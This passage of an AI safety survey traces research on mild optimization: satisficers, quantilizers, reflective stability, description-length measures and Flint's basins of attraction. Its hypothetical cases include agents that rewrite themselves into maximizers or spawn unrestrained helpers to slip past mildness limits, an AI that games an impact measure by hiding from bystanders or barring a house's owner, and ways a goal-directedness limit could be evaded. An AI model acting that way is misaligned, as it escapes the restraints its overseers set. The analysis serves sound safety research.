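A maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility, while a satisficer sometimes makes a different one and so can only do as well or worse. Any satisficer that has a strategy for reaching its threshold can therefore also reach it by becoming a maximizer. This is the simpler option when the strategy is complicated and the satisficer can easily rewrite itself. Armstrong concluded that we should assume satisficers are about as dangerous as maximizers unless their designers find a very good way to forbid such rewriting. He made an exception for cases where other agents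 punish maximizers.

The inequality assumes an ideal maximizer. A real program can't calculate the expected utility of every possible action, and one that tries may run out of time and do worse than a program that settles for an adequate plan.

Several commenters asked why a satisficer would become a maximizer if it could already reach its threshold. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximizer is also an acceptable option. This shows that a satisficer *may* become a maximizer, which is a weaker claim than the title of his post suggests. If both options are acceptable, the outcome depends on how the satisficer chooses between them, and it would remain a satisficer if it left its program unchanged whenever that was acceptable.

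In some cases a satisficer can reach its threshold only by rewriting itself. A commenter imagined Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips, on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and then 10 if she refuses the 9. As a satisficer she can't refuse, because 9 meets her threshold. Her expected prize is therefore $\frac12\cdot8+\frac12\cdot9=8.5$, which is below her threshold. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will refuse the 9, and her expected prize will be $\frac12\cdot8+\frac12\cdot10=9$.

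Armstrong added the example to his post, but it doesn't quite show that Sally must become a maximizer. Raising her threshold to 10 would also make her refuse the first offer and give the same expected prize. A satisficer that chose a complete strategy in advance and kept to it wouldn't have to rewrite itself, because it would choose to refuse the 9. Armstrong took this to mean that such an agent already behaves like a maximizer. As another commenter pointed out, it does so only when the threshold leaves no choice. When several strategies are good enough, the original tie-breaking rule still applies.

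One might require the agent to keep its expected utility above the threshold from then on. Armstrong had tried and failed to design something like this. Once such an agent reached its threshold, it would blind itself or switch itself off, because without new information its estimate could never fall.

Another proposal was to build satisfaction into the utility function, so that paperclips beyond a certain number added no value. Armstrong replied that this agent is a maximizer from the start, with a bounded utility function, and the disagreement was mostly about terminology. The most practical objection was that a satisficer can cause trouble without changing at all, because a simple way to reach a threshold is often to build a helper that gathers as many resources as it can. The helper may carry on after the threshold is reached.

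### The other-izer problem

The missing property is reflective stability, which Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, distinguished from the weaker property of reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it approves of building another agent like itself, and reflectively stable if it approves *only* of building such agents. A satisficer is consistent, because another satisficer would be good enough, but it isn't stable, because a maximizer would be good enough too. A harmful agent may also be stable. For example, an agent whose utility function counts only paperclips is stable in its goal, since it would build only agents that also pursue paperclips.

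The Arbital article that described the wasteful satisficer also considered the "meliorizer", an agent that replaces its current policy only with one of higher expected utility. If it starts with plan 3 of the eight, it may move to plan 5 and then to plan 8, and it stops when it can't find an improvement. It is more realistic than a maximizer because it only has to compare two policies at a time. But its mildness depends on where it starts and how poor its search is. It also isn't stable, since becoming a maximizer may count as an improvement.

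Yudkowsky therefore posed the "other-izer" problem, which is to find a rule other than maximizing, satisficing or meliorizing that an agent with limited computing power could follow. The agent should approve of successors that use the rule, and preferably of no others. For mild optimization, he also wanted an adjustable setting for optimization strength.

Yudkowsky also wanted the optimization done by helpers and subsystems to count toward the agent's total. A clever person who dislikes work might build an AI to do it, which may take little effort and still lead to very strong optimization. Defining "helper" is difficult, because even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a chosen state. He suggested that building a second AI might be acceptable if that AI were equally mild.

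In the earlier example, the quantilizer itself is 2 bits from the uniform reference, but plan 7 starts a second program. Suppose that program picks the best of 1,024 further options. If we give those options equal weight too, the program's choice adds 10 bits whenever it runs, which is half the time, so counting this helper raises the average total from 2 bits to 7. This calculation needs a second reference, for the program's options. Yudkowsky's 2008 score doesn't require adding up the parts, because it depends only on the final outcome, however many helpers contributed to it, but it needs a reference over outcomes instead.

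The quantilizer solves part of the problem. It has an adjustable setting, $q$, and an explicit rule for choosing among good options. Unlike a satisficer, it isn't free to build a maximizer whenever that would be good enough. If building one has a probability of one in a million under the reference distribution, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ builds one with a probability of at most one in 10,000.

That limit applies only to a single choice, so it does not guarantee stability. If the quantilizer made 10,000 independent choices at that rate, it would have about a 63% chance of building at least one maximizer, compared with about 1% for the reference. A reference based on what usually happens can also rule out good results along with bad ones. If a good long-term future is very unlikely by default, a quantilizer will tend to fall short of it. Taylor and colleagues considered the main difficulty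 to be finding a reference that is both safe and strong enough for the task.

### The 2016 agenda

In July 2016 MIRI announced that it would devote about half of its research time to the new agenda by Taylor and colleagues. Mild optimization was the seventh of the agenda's eight topics, next to impact measures, which try to limit how much an AI changes the world. According to the announcement, mild optimization limits the resources that go into a decision, whereas an impact measure limits the decision's effects.

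A system with an impact measure still needs to be mild, because it can pursue low impact too hard. Taylor and colleagues imagined an AI that discreetly uses every resource it has to stop bystanders from noticing it. In another of their examples, an AI builds a house for someone and then keeps that person from moving in, because living there would affect the person's career and the local economy. A mild optimizer would exploit such flaws in the measure less aggressively.

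The agenda listed several existing forms of restraint. Game programmers limit how many moves ahead a computer opponent searches, so that people have a chance of winning. Engineers stop training a model early so that it doesn't fit its data too closely. Most AI systems of the time were mild only because they weren't capable of much else, and according to the agenda, this was unlikely to last.

They wanted something more principled, perhaps a penalty for optimizing too hard, like the penalties engineers use to keep models simple. But they could not write one down, because "it is not yet clear how to measure optimization". They mentioned two related quantities. One is Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which averages a system's performance over many environments. The other is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence what it later observes.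 Both are closer to measures of capability. A chess program has the same capability whether it is playing to win or letting a child win, so a measure of capability can't show how hard it is optimizing in a particular game.

Their suggestions for further work were tentative. Researchers could look for a penalty on displayed intelligence that leads a system to finish its task quickly and with few resources, rather than just act stupidly. They could build versions of Atari games with deliberate glitches and search for methods that score well without exploiting the glitches. They could also extend quantilizers to cases where the reference is hard to specify.

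Another suggestion would reduce the need for a measure. If designers could build systems that never modify themselves or hand computation over to the outside world, they might gradually increase a system's capabilities until its results were good enough, and then stop. They could adjust the level of capability by trial and error, even if the settings weren't comparable across tasks. But they would first have to solve the problem of helpers, and someone would still have to notice when the increase had gone too far.

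### A theorem about choosing successors

A later paper, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, proves its title claim for agents that satisfy two assumptions. This result suggests that reflective stability and mildness may be hard to combine.

An agent faces a numbered list of options. Each option is a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over a fixed, finite set of outcomes. The proof's first assumption, consequentialism, is that the agent's choice depends only on this list. This assumption allows random choice and even quite foolish rules, such as always taking the first option or taking the option whose expected value is closest to 12.

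The second assumption, reflective stability, is defined by how a retiring leader chooses a successor. The leader knows the probability of each situation the successor might face, but not which one will occur, and the choice doesn't affect those probabilities. If some candidate would produce the same distribution of outcomes as the leader in every situation, the leader's choice must lead to the same overall result as choosing that candidate. This must hold for every possible set of candidates and situations.

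A satisficer fails this test. Suppose the leader takes the first option on the list with at least a 95% chance of producing a pink car, and consider three situations with two options each. In situation A the chances are 96% and 98%, so the leader takes 96%. In B they are 98% and 96%, so the leader takes 98%. In C both are 96%. The leader now has to choose between two successors, knowing that two of the situations are equally likely:

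| Possible situations | First candidate | Second candidate | Who acts as the leader would? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 96% in A, 98% in B; average 97% | 96% in A, 96% in B; average 96% | First |
| A or C | 98% in A, 96% in C; average 97% | 96% in A, 96% in C; average 96% | Second |

In both rows the leader's list contains a 97% option followed by a 96% option. The leader's choice depends only on the list, so it must be the same in both rows. But stability requires choosing the first candidate in one row and the second in the other, so the leader's choice can't be stable in both.

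The general proof uses the same trick. It treats lotteries as points in space. In A, the leader could have moved from the chosen point toward a higher chance of a pink car, and in B toward a lower one. Whenever an agent leaves opposite directions open like this, one can construct two choices of successor that the agent can't tell apart but that require different answers. A stable agent's open directions must therefore all lie on one side of a flat surface through zero, apart from ties on the surface itself. The direction at right angles to that surface assigns each outcome a utility, and the agent always chooses a lottery with the highest expected utility available.

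If two different lotteries have the same expected utility, a stable agent can't be indifferent and pick arbitrarily. It must have a second ranking to decide between them, and if necessary a third, and so on. The converse is easier to prove, because a maximizer's copy does at least as well as any other candidate in every situation, and therefore on average.

*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* summarizes the usual argument for maximizing expected utility: people who don't do so violate certain axioms, and are then disposed to make series of choices that leave them worse off than they needed to be. The theorem about successors, by contrast, doesn't assume that the agent wants to avoid losses, or even that it has preferences. The economist Peter Hammond had published an earlier derivation from consequentialist premises, based on decision trees, in *Consequentialist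 Foundations for Expected Utility* in 1988.

The theorem doesn't show that satisficers turn into maximizers, because an unstable agent may change in either direction. In the second row of the table, the leader appoints a successor who is more effective in situation A. With the candidates in a different order, the same rule can lead the leader to appoint a less effective one. A stable agent isn't necessarily dangerous either, because the theorem doesn't restrict what the agent maximizes. Maximizing a utility function that gave proper weight to everything people care about would be harmless, but mild optimization is meant for cases in which nobody can write such a function down.

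Stability over every conceivable set of candidates is also a very demanding requirement. A real system will face only some of them, and it may remain stable in all the cases that matter. The proof's author hoped that something similar would apply to thinking, since choosing a plan is a little like choosing the agent one will be when the time comes to act, but also listed reasons for doubt. For example, thinking improves an agent's predictions, so the probabilities change while it chooses.

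Dropping the first assumption, consequentialism, leaves more room to avoid the theorem's conclusion. The satisficer in the table fails because it is given only the numbers 97% and 96%, so it can't tell which candidate resembles it. If it could examine the candidates themselves, it could choose the one that follows its own rule. That would violate consequentialism as the theorem defines it, because the choice would no longer depend only on the probabilities of the outcomes.

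Whether the theorem applies to a quantilizer depends on its reference distribution. If the reference gives fixed probabilities to positions on the list, the theorem applies, and a quantilizer that tosses a coin between two different lotteries is unstable. If the reference depends on what the options are, so that "build a maximizer" is very unlikely wherever it appears on the list, the theorem doesn't apply. A mild agent that is also stable in the theorem's sense would need this kind of information about its options, beyond their outcomes. A reference distribution can supply it, but so could a rule that rejects certain kinds of successor.

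## 2015 to 2023: description length as a neutral yardstick

If a measure of optimization strength needs a reference distribution, perhaps one can be derived mathematically rather than chosen. The best-known candidate gives more weight to things with shorter descriptions. It is based on Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs $x$ on a chosen universal machine (a computer that can imitate any other). A million zeros have low complexity because a short loop can print them. A record of a million coin tosses almost always has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that outputs it is much shorter than the record itself.

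The universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, gives each object a weight of about $2^{-K(x)}$. An object whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of about 1/1,024. If no program is the beginning of another, the weights add up to at most 1, so they can serve as probabilities. Each weight is roughly the chance that the machine produces that object when coin tosses determine the bits of its program.

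This prior handles several cases where counting fails. Whole numbers can't all have equal weight, but each has a shortest program and so a weight. If plan 1 comes in 57 folder colours, naming the colour adds about 5.8 bits to the description, so each variant gets roughly 1/57 of the plan's old weight and the total hardly changes. A short program can convert a cube's side length into its volume, so it makes little difference which one we describe.

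The remaining choice is the machine. The invariance theorem limits its effect. Suppose $U$ and $V$ are two universal machines, and an interpreter that lets $V$ run $U$'s programs is $c$ bits long. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest program for $x$ on $U$ gives a program for $x$ on $V$, so

$$K_V(x)\;\le\;K_U(x)+c,$$

with the same $c$ for every $x$. A second interpreter gives the same kind of bound in the other direction. If $x$ has a complexity of a billion bits and the interpreters are a few thousand bits long, the choice of machine hardly matters. No program can calculate $K$ for every object, but one might still hope for a definition in principle and approximate it in practice.

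### An intelligence measure and its biased machines

Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, published in 2007, put this hope to use. An agent $\pi$ interacts with an environment $\mu$, such as a game, and receives rewards. Let $V_\mu^\pi$ be its expected total reward, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Its intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_\mu 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi,$$

where the sum covers all computable environments. Simple environments count for more than complicated ones. Although this is a measure of capability, it is a good test of whether the universal prior is neutral.

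Hibbard (2008) reports in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that Legg and Hutter thought one could pick any universal machine, because complexity depends on the machine only up to a constant, though they cautioned that the choice could affect how agents compare. Hibbard proved that this choice can determine the result almost completely. For any environment, such as noughts and crosses, one can build a new machine on which the program "1" runs that environment. A program that starts with eleven zeros runs whatever follows them on the old machine, and every other program fails to halt.

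The new machine is still universal, because it can run every old program with 11 extra bits. But noughts and crosses now has a weight of 1/2, while all other environments together have a weight of less than 1/1,000. An agent that plays this game perfectly and fails at everything else therefore scores higher than one that excels everywhere else but fails at this game.

The trouble comes from the exponent in the formula's $2^{-K}$. Adding 11 bits to a billion-bit length changes the length very little, but it divides the weight by 2,048.

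If the measure weights all environments equally, it cannot distinguish between agents. Hibbard considered environments with a finite number of internal states that never return to the same state. If every such environment of a given size has equal weight, every agent gets the same score, the average of the possible rewards, because each environment that rewards an action is matched by one that punishes it and past experience is no guide to the future. The measure therefore has to favor some environments. Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with numerical operations to make them more like the physical world, and setting a minimum program length so that a few environments could not dominate. This is a sensible way to choose a reference distribution, but it does not remove the need to choose one.

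### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) took the argument further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* by studying AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined in 2000. AIXI starts with a universal prior over environments, updates it on what it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, but it gets the highest possible intelligence score if the score and the agent use the same machine. Leike and Hutter showed that a different machine can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including one that does nothing.

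Let $\pi$ be the policy to enforce, and let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, meaning the average of all computable environments weighted by a universal prior. The construction adds one environment, $\nu$. As long as the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ behaves exactly as $\xi$ predicts. The first time the agent does anything else, $\nu$ cuts its reward to zero forever. The new mixture is

$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi ,$$

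where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. It still gives every computable environment some weight, so it is as universal as the old one.

Suppose $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the agent has followed $\pi$ so far. Because $\nu$ and $\xi$ have made identical predictions, their relative weights are still about 99% and 1%. If the agent now departs from $\pi$, it expects zero reward with a probability of about 99% and at most the maximum reward of 1 otherwise, so its expected reward is at most about 0.0099. If it keeps to $\pi$, it expects whatever $\pi$ would earn under $\xi$. Whenever that is more than 0.01, the agent keeps to $\pi$ and never learns that $\nu$ is wrong about what happens if it departs.

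Leike and Hutter called this a dogmatic prior. By choosing a terrible policy for $\pi$, they obtained a version of AIXI that scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original machine. If the dogmatic machine defines the score instead, the same construction can bring any computable policy arbitrarily close to the maximum, so "do nothing" can count as almost perfectly intelligent. They concluded that the measure is subjective.

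Leike and Hutter acknowledged that such machines are unnatural, but found no good rule for excluding them. Running the original machine's programs on the dogmatic one takes only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, rounded up, which is 7 bits when $\varepsilon=0.01$. Translating in the other direction requires a description of $\pi$, which is also short when $\pi$ is "do nothing". One could allow only machines with short translations to and from some standard machine, but someone would have to choose the standard. Markus Müller had earlier looked for a natural weighting of machines based on how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable weighting exists.

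The universal prior does much better at pure prediction. When it predicts a computable sequence of zeros and ones, changing the universal machine adds at most a constant to the bound on the number of mistakes, because each new digit arrives regardless of what was predicted and corrects a bad starting point. AIXI also chooses actions, and a prior that predicts disaster from some of them can keep it from collecting the evidence that would correct that prediction. A reference distribution for optimization strength has a similar problem, because it represents "no optimization" by stipulation and no incoming data corrects it.

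### Is a constant small?

For Yudkowsky's score the damage is more limited than for the intelligence measure. With the universal prior as the reference, an outcome's score is

$$S(x)=-\log_2\sum_{y\succeq x}2^{-K(y)} .$$

If changing the machine alters every description length by at most $c$ bits, it also alters the score by at most $c$ bits, because the logarithm turns the factor of $2^c$ into an added $c$ bits.

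Whether $c$ is small depends on what it is compared with. In *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics*, Ebtekar and Hutter (2023) used Kolmogorov complexity to define the entropy of a physical system, and asked how much that entropy could depend on the choice of computer. They assumed a deliberately large interpreter of 12 gibibytes, or about $10^{11}$ bits, which corresponds to a difference of less than $10^{-12}$ joules per kelvin. An 18-gram ice cube gains about 22 joules per kelvin when it melts, or more than $10^{24}$ bits, so the choice of computer has a negligible effect.

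The thresholds in AI safety are much smaller than that. Choosing the best of eight plans scores 3 bits against a uniform reference, and a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ is less than 7 bits away from its reference. A one-kibibyte interpreter is 8,192 bits long. The theorem gives only an upper limit on disagreement, so two ordinary programming languages may well agree much more closely on a given object, but the theorem can't guarantee agreement to within 3 bits.

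An example with eight plans shows how little is ruled out by requiring the reference to be a universal prior. Mixing any computable distribution with a tiny share of a universal prior produces another universal prior, as Leike and Hutter showed for environments. So plan 8 can have a weight of about 1/2 on one universal machine and about 1/64 on another. Always choosing plan 8 then counts as about 1 bit of optimization on the first machine and about 6 bits on the second. For a quantilizer, a difference of 7 bits between two references can weaken the guarantee on expected cost by a factor of 128.

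Researchers could agree on one standard machine, much as people agreed on the kilogram. Scores would then be comparable, but they would rest on a convention. Ebtekar and Hutter hope that the laws of nature can instead determine which descriptions are short. They imagine a computer with a microscopic control head that moves along long tapes. The head would be too small to hold hidden data, so it couldn't favour noughts and crosses the way Hibbard's machine does. They have not yet made this argument rigorous, and even if it works, a small control head could still leave a discrepancy of a few bits.

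The universal prior may also be a poor model of "no optimization", whichever machine is used to define it. The prior favors short descriptions, and "make as many paperclips as possible" is a shorter instruction than "make 1,234,567 paperclips". In *Simplicity and Complexity in Combinatorial Optimization*, Dingle and Hutter (2026) argued that under certain circumstances the extreme solutions to a problem are more likely to be simple, and that sampling candidates by algorithmic probability, as the universal prior does, may be an effective way to optimize. If so, a quantilizer that used this prior as its reference would start from a distribution that already favors extremes.

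### Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, used the universal prior in a way that avoids the dogmatic trap. Her measure, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023*, rates how strongly a policy deserves to be described as pursuing a goal.

Any policy is perfectly optimal for some goal, because one can always invent a utility function that rewards acting exactly as the policy does. One can also invent beliefs under which everything else leads to disaster, as in the dogmatic prior. Kosoy's remedy is to charge for the complexity of both. In the version based on chance, the score is

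$$g'(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\left[\log_2\frac{1}{\Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big(E_{M,\pi'}[U]\ge E_{M,\pi}[U]\big)}-K(U,M)\right].$$

Here $\xi$ is a universal prior over policies, unlike the mixture of environments above. $U$ is a goal, and $M$ is a universal machine that defines the beliefs we ascribe to the agent, so $E_{M,\pi}[U]$ is the utility that someone with those beliefs would expect from $\pi$. The first term measures how rarely a policy drawn from $\xi$ does at least as well as $\pi$. The second subtracts the length of the shortest program that describes the goal and the beliefs together. The "sup" means we take the goal and beliefs that make the difference as large as possible.

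Suppose a policy drawn from $\xi$ has a $2^{-1000}$ chance of playing chess as well as a certain program, and that it takes 300 bits to describe the goal of winning at chess and suitable beliefs. The program then scores at least $1000 - 300 = 700$ bits. For a fixed goal and fixed beliefs, the first term is Yudkowsky's score, with policies in place of outcomes and the universal prior as the reference distribution.

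A uniform prior can't replace the universal prior here, as a commenter pointed out on *PreDCA Vanessa Kosoy's alignment protocol*, an account of Kosoy's plan for an AI that works out its user's goals by a similar formula. A device might face eight buttons 1,000 times and press the same one every time. If every sequence of presses were equally likely, the chance of matching the device's sequence would be $8^{-1000}$, which is worth 3,000 bits. The goal "press that button every time" might take 50 bits to describe, so the device would score 2,950 bits and count as far more goal-directed than the chess program. Under the universal prior, "press that button every time" is also a simple *policy*, with a weight of about $2^{-50}$, so the two terms nearly cancel and the device scores about zero.

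The complexity penalty on beliefs handles the dogmatic prior in the same way. A machine under which any departure from $\pi$ leads to disaster must contain a description of $\pi$, so $K(U,M)$ rises by about as much as the interpretation gains. As a result, changing the machine used to measure complexity changes Kosoy's score by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter had shown that this does not hold for the intelligence measure. Kosoy also considered a simpler version with fixed beliefs, but its score depends on the machine used to define those beliefs.

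But the score still depends on the choice of machine, up to an additive constant. A policy's score can exceed the policy's complexity by at most a constant, so policies for choosing among eight plans all score within a constant of zero, and their scores don't reliably distinguish them. The score is fully independent of the machine only when it is infinite, since adding a constant to infinity changes nothing, and no computable policy has an infinite score.

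Kosoy slightly preferred another version, which replaces the first term with the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well:

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\left[\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\right],$$

where the minimum covers every policy $\pi'$ that does at least as well as $\pi$ on $U$. It is an open question whether the two versions always agree up to a constant.

A later comment on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* suggested, without proving it, that some strongly goal-directed programs may get a low score because explicit optimization algorithms are simple. Once a goal and a set of beliefs are specified, "examine every option and take the best" adds only a few lines. The simplest policy that matches a ruthless maximizer may therefore be barely longer than the description of its goal and beliefs, which leaves a small difference. If so, a safety limit on $g$ could allow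 exactly the kind of program it is meant to stop. Later measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness in 2024 and a simplest-distribution baseline in 2026, instead used random or uninformed behaviour as their zero point.

Even without this drawback, the score would be awkward to use as a restraint, because it is based on whichever goal best fits the behaviour, while designers want to know how hard a system is optimizing one particular proxy. If a chess program deliberately loses to a child by a narrow margin, the goal "lose narrowly" may fit its behaviour very well, and the program may score as high as when it plays to win.

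### Bits that are only units of utility

The alignment researcher John Wentworth connected optimization with description length in another way in 2021, without a universal machine. He used a code designed around the goal. Given a utility function $U$ over a finite set of outcomes, define a probability distribution that favours outcomes with high utility:

$$P_U(x)=\frac{2^{U(x)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y 2^{U(y)} .$$

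The most efficient code for this distribution gives short names to likely outcomes and long names to unlikely ones. Ignoring rounding, the name of $x$ has length

$$-\log_2 P_U(x)=\log_2 Z-U(x)\ \text{ bits}.$$

The first term on the right is the same for every outcome, so an agent minimizes expected length exactly when it maximizes expected utility. In this sense, maximizing utility is the same as making the world easy to describe in a code that reflects what the agent wants.

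This looks like a measure in bits that uses the sizes of utilities as well as their order, which Yudkowsky's score doesn't. In 2023 *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explained why it isn't a measure of optimization strength. If one action leads to a description 5 bits shorter than another, that only means its expected utility is 5 units higher. The unit of utility is arbitrary, so the number of bits is too. The eight plans with scores 1 to 8 show the effect:

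| Outcome | Length of its name | Length with all utilities doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Plan 8 | 1.0 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Plan 7 | 2.0 bits | 2.4 bits |
| Plan 1 | 8.0 bits | 14.4 bits |

Plan 8 is 7 bits ahead of plan 1 in the first column and 14 bits ahead in the second, although the agent's preferences are the same in both. Adding a constant to all the utilities has no effect, because $\log_2 Z$ rises by the same amount. Splitting plan 1 into many colours doesn't affect the differences between plans, though it can affect their individual values. So the equivalence avoids the problem relabelling causes for counting if one looks only at those differences, but it has no fixed unit.

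One commenter suggested that real systems might provide the unit. Many systems choose better options more often without always choosing the best, and how sharply they favor better options shows how large a difference in utility must be before they respond to it. The distribution $P_U$ is an example, since a KL penalty produces it when the reference is uniform and the penalty is one point per bit. Another participant asked where the scale comes from. In a system with a KL penalty, the designers set it when they choose $\beta$. That helps them judge the strength of their own system, but it gives no common scale for systems that weren't designed with a KL penalty.

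### Frozen rooms and tidy rooms

Alex Altair's *Draft: Detecting optimization* (2023) addresses the problem of goals declared after the event. Yudkowsky had handled it by comparing description lengths, and Altair reached a similar answer through probability. Twenty heads in a row are as likely as any other sequence of twenty tosses of a fair coin, but they convince people that the coin is not fair because it could be one that always lands heads. Even if only one coin in a thousand does, twenty heads make that explanation about a thousand times more probable than a fair coin. For an irregular sequence, the only rival explanation is a coin made to produce that exact sequence, which is too improbable in advance to be worth considering.

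Kolmogorov complexity detects such patterns in general, including ones people overlook, such as the binary digits of pi. Altair therefore proposed that a system is objectively being optimized if the complexity of its state is falling. In the discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a commenter had objected that if disorder is only a matter of what we don't know, then ice cubes melt because we become more uncertain about them, which seems wrong. Altair replied that an ice cube has a lower complexity than the same amount of liquid water, whatever anyone knows about it.

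There is a real link with the score of 2008. Suppose a system has $2^N$ possible states, and it reaches one that scores $S$ bits by simple counting. Only $2^{N-S}$ states are at least as good. To describe the state, one can give the ranking and then the state's position on that short list, so

$$K(x)\;\le\;N-S+K(\text{ranking})+\text{a small overhead}.$$

A typical state has a complexity of about $N$. If the goal is easy to state and the score is high, the state's complexity must be well below $N$. Altair thought goals would usually be simple enough, because an optimizer that represents its goal inside itself has to fit that goal into a small part of the system.

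The reverse doesn't hold. If someone leaves a window open on a winter night and 18 grams of water in a glass freeze, the complexity of the water falls by more than $10^{24}$ bits, though nobody aimed at this. Altair could accept the result, because he was willing to speak of optimization without an agent. But a measure that scores freezing water so highly is of little use for telling how hard an AI is pursuing a proxy.

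Suppose a robot tidies a room containing 100 objects, each of which could be in any of 1,024 places. A messy arrangement takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and a tidy one that follows a simple rule takes perhaps 100, so tidying removes 900 bits. But the robot's motors give off heat, and one joule released into a room at ordinary temperature adds about $3.5\times10^{20}$ bits to the complexity of the air. The room as a whole is therefore more complex than before, and under the proposal, that counts as the opposite of optimization. The proposal gives the expected answer only if we count the positions of the objects and ignore the air.

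The answer also depends on the goal. If the owner wants the objects in spots that follow no rule, putting them there may not lower the complexity at all. A machine that thoroughly shuffles a new pack of cards raises the pack's complexity by about 226 bits.

Altair said in 2023 that he was still working through the mathematics. *Draft: Inferring minimizers*, the follow-up, was meant to extend the idea from coin tosses to changing physical systems, but it breaks off before doing so.

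A later version of the idea accounts for the heat. In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C builds on Ebtekar and Hutter. The second law of thermodynamics rules out any lasting fall in the entropy of an isolated system, so Daniel C treats optimization as lowering the entropy of one part of the system, where entropy is essentially the complexity of that part's state. Something else has to make up for the reduction. The robot can release heat into the air, or it can record where each object used to be, which moves the disorder into its memory. Or it may already have information about the mess, such as a list of where everything lies. The list and the arrangement of the objects then contain the same information, and the robot can remove one copy without increasing entropy anywhere else.

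Daniel C argued that, on this account, a system's capacity to optimize is an objective fact about it. If the robot's memory is nearly full of data that no program can compress, it has little room for recording more of the mess, whatever an observer believes about it. The account still requires someone to say which part of the world counts as the thing optimized, and how finely to divide its states. Ebtekar and Hutter want a division under which the system's next state depends only on its present one, but when real systems have such a division is an open problem. Description lengths also still depend on the choice of computer. That choice makes no practical difference to the $10^{24}$ bits of the frozen glass, but even a one-kibibyte interpreter is about nine times as long as the 900 bits the robot removed.

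Altair's later research group, Dovetail, defines bits of optimization only for systems whose states already have a probability measure, so its definition again depends on a reference distribution.

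## 2020 to 2022: measuring or limiting the search instead of the result

The measures described so far compare a system's result or behaviour with a set of alternatives, which raises the problem of how to weight those alternatives. Around 2020, some researchers turned to the process that leads to the result. One can ask whether that process recovers from a disturbance, or how much work it does, without mentioning a reference distribution.

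In 2020 the AI safety researcher Alex Flint proposed that a system is optimizing if it tends to move from many starting points into a small set of end states, and still gets there when something disturbs it on the way. He called the end states the target configuration set and the starting points the basin of attraction.

His simplest example is a short program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess of 1.0 and repeatedly adjusts the guess in whichever direction makes $(x^2-2)^2$ smaller. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next steps bring it back toward 1.414. The target set contains only $\sqrt{2}$, and the basin contains every guess from which the program recovers. With the step size in Flint's code, −1 and 100 are outside the basin, because a guess of −1 leads to the negative root and a guess of 100 makes the program overshoot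 by more at every step.

A larger example is a sealed chamber that contains builders, materials, food and a blueprint. If someone removes a wall at night, the builders replace it the next day, and the chamber still ends up with a house in it. Flint did not count billiard balls, a satellite or a bottle cap as optimizing. Billiard balls come to rest, but moving one changes where they stop. A satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't bring back a molecule that someone has put outside.

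The definition applies to the chamber as a whole, so nobody has to identify which part does the optimizing or imagine the world without that part, which is where Altair got stuck in 2012. A tree also meets the definition because it regrows after someone cuts it down, even though it can't be divided into an optimizer and a thing being optimized. One reviewer thought the definition was too broad because it implies that bacteria optimize for infection and a warming planet optimizes for heat. The reviewer wanted to reserve the concern about AI for systems that can also learn what kind of world they are in.

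Flint's test can distinguish some systems that a score of outcomes can't. Of the three systems that ended up with plan 8 in the earlier example, the one that drew it from a hat fails, because if someone swaps its slip for another, it keeps the new plan. The system that examines all eight plans returns to plan 8, and so does the one with a stored instruction, provided it rereads the instruction. To tell those two apart, one would have to change the scores. If plans 7 and 8 swap scores, only the system that examines the plans will switch to plan 7.

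### Basin size and robustness as degrees

Flint regarded optimization as a matter of degree. A ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from anywhere on the slopes, but a barrier will stop it. If a robot has the job of getting the ball to the bottom, it can lift the ball over the barrier, so the valley with the robot is the stronger optimizing system. In the discussion that followed, he suggested measuring the degree by the size of the target set relative to the basin. On a logarithmic scale, with $\mu$ for size, that is

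$$\log_2\frac{\mu(\text{basin})}{\mu(\text{target set})}\ \text{ bits}.$$

This is Yudkowsky's 2008 score with the basin as the space of outcomes and the target set as the outcomes that are good enough, and it has the same weakness. A commenter imagined a program that only sets a variable to zero. If the variable has 8 binary digits, it has 256 possible starting values and one end value, so the program scores 8 bits. With 64 binary digits the program scores 64 bits, though its task is no harder. The commenter suggested choosing the simplest description of the system's possible states, but expected the answer to still depend on a prior.

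Robustness has a similar problem. Flint proposed counting the dimensions along which one can disturb a system and measuring how large a disturbance it can absorb, but this requires deciding what counts as one dimension and how to compare the size of a shove with that of a temperature change. Another commenter pointed out that flicking a switch is a tiny disturbance, yet it turns a powerful AI into a system that optimizes nothing. To rank disturbances sensibly, one would already have to know which part of the system does the optimizing.

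Some comparisons don't require sizes. If two systems have the same target set, and one recovers from every disturbance the other does and from some others too, it is at least as robust under any weighting of the disturbances. Such cases are rare, and even Flint's own pair doesn't qualify. Changing a single digit in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball to the top of the valley, which can't happen in a valley without a robot.

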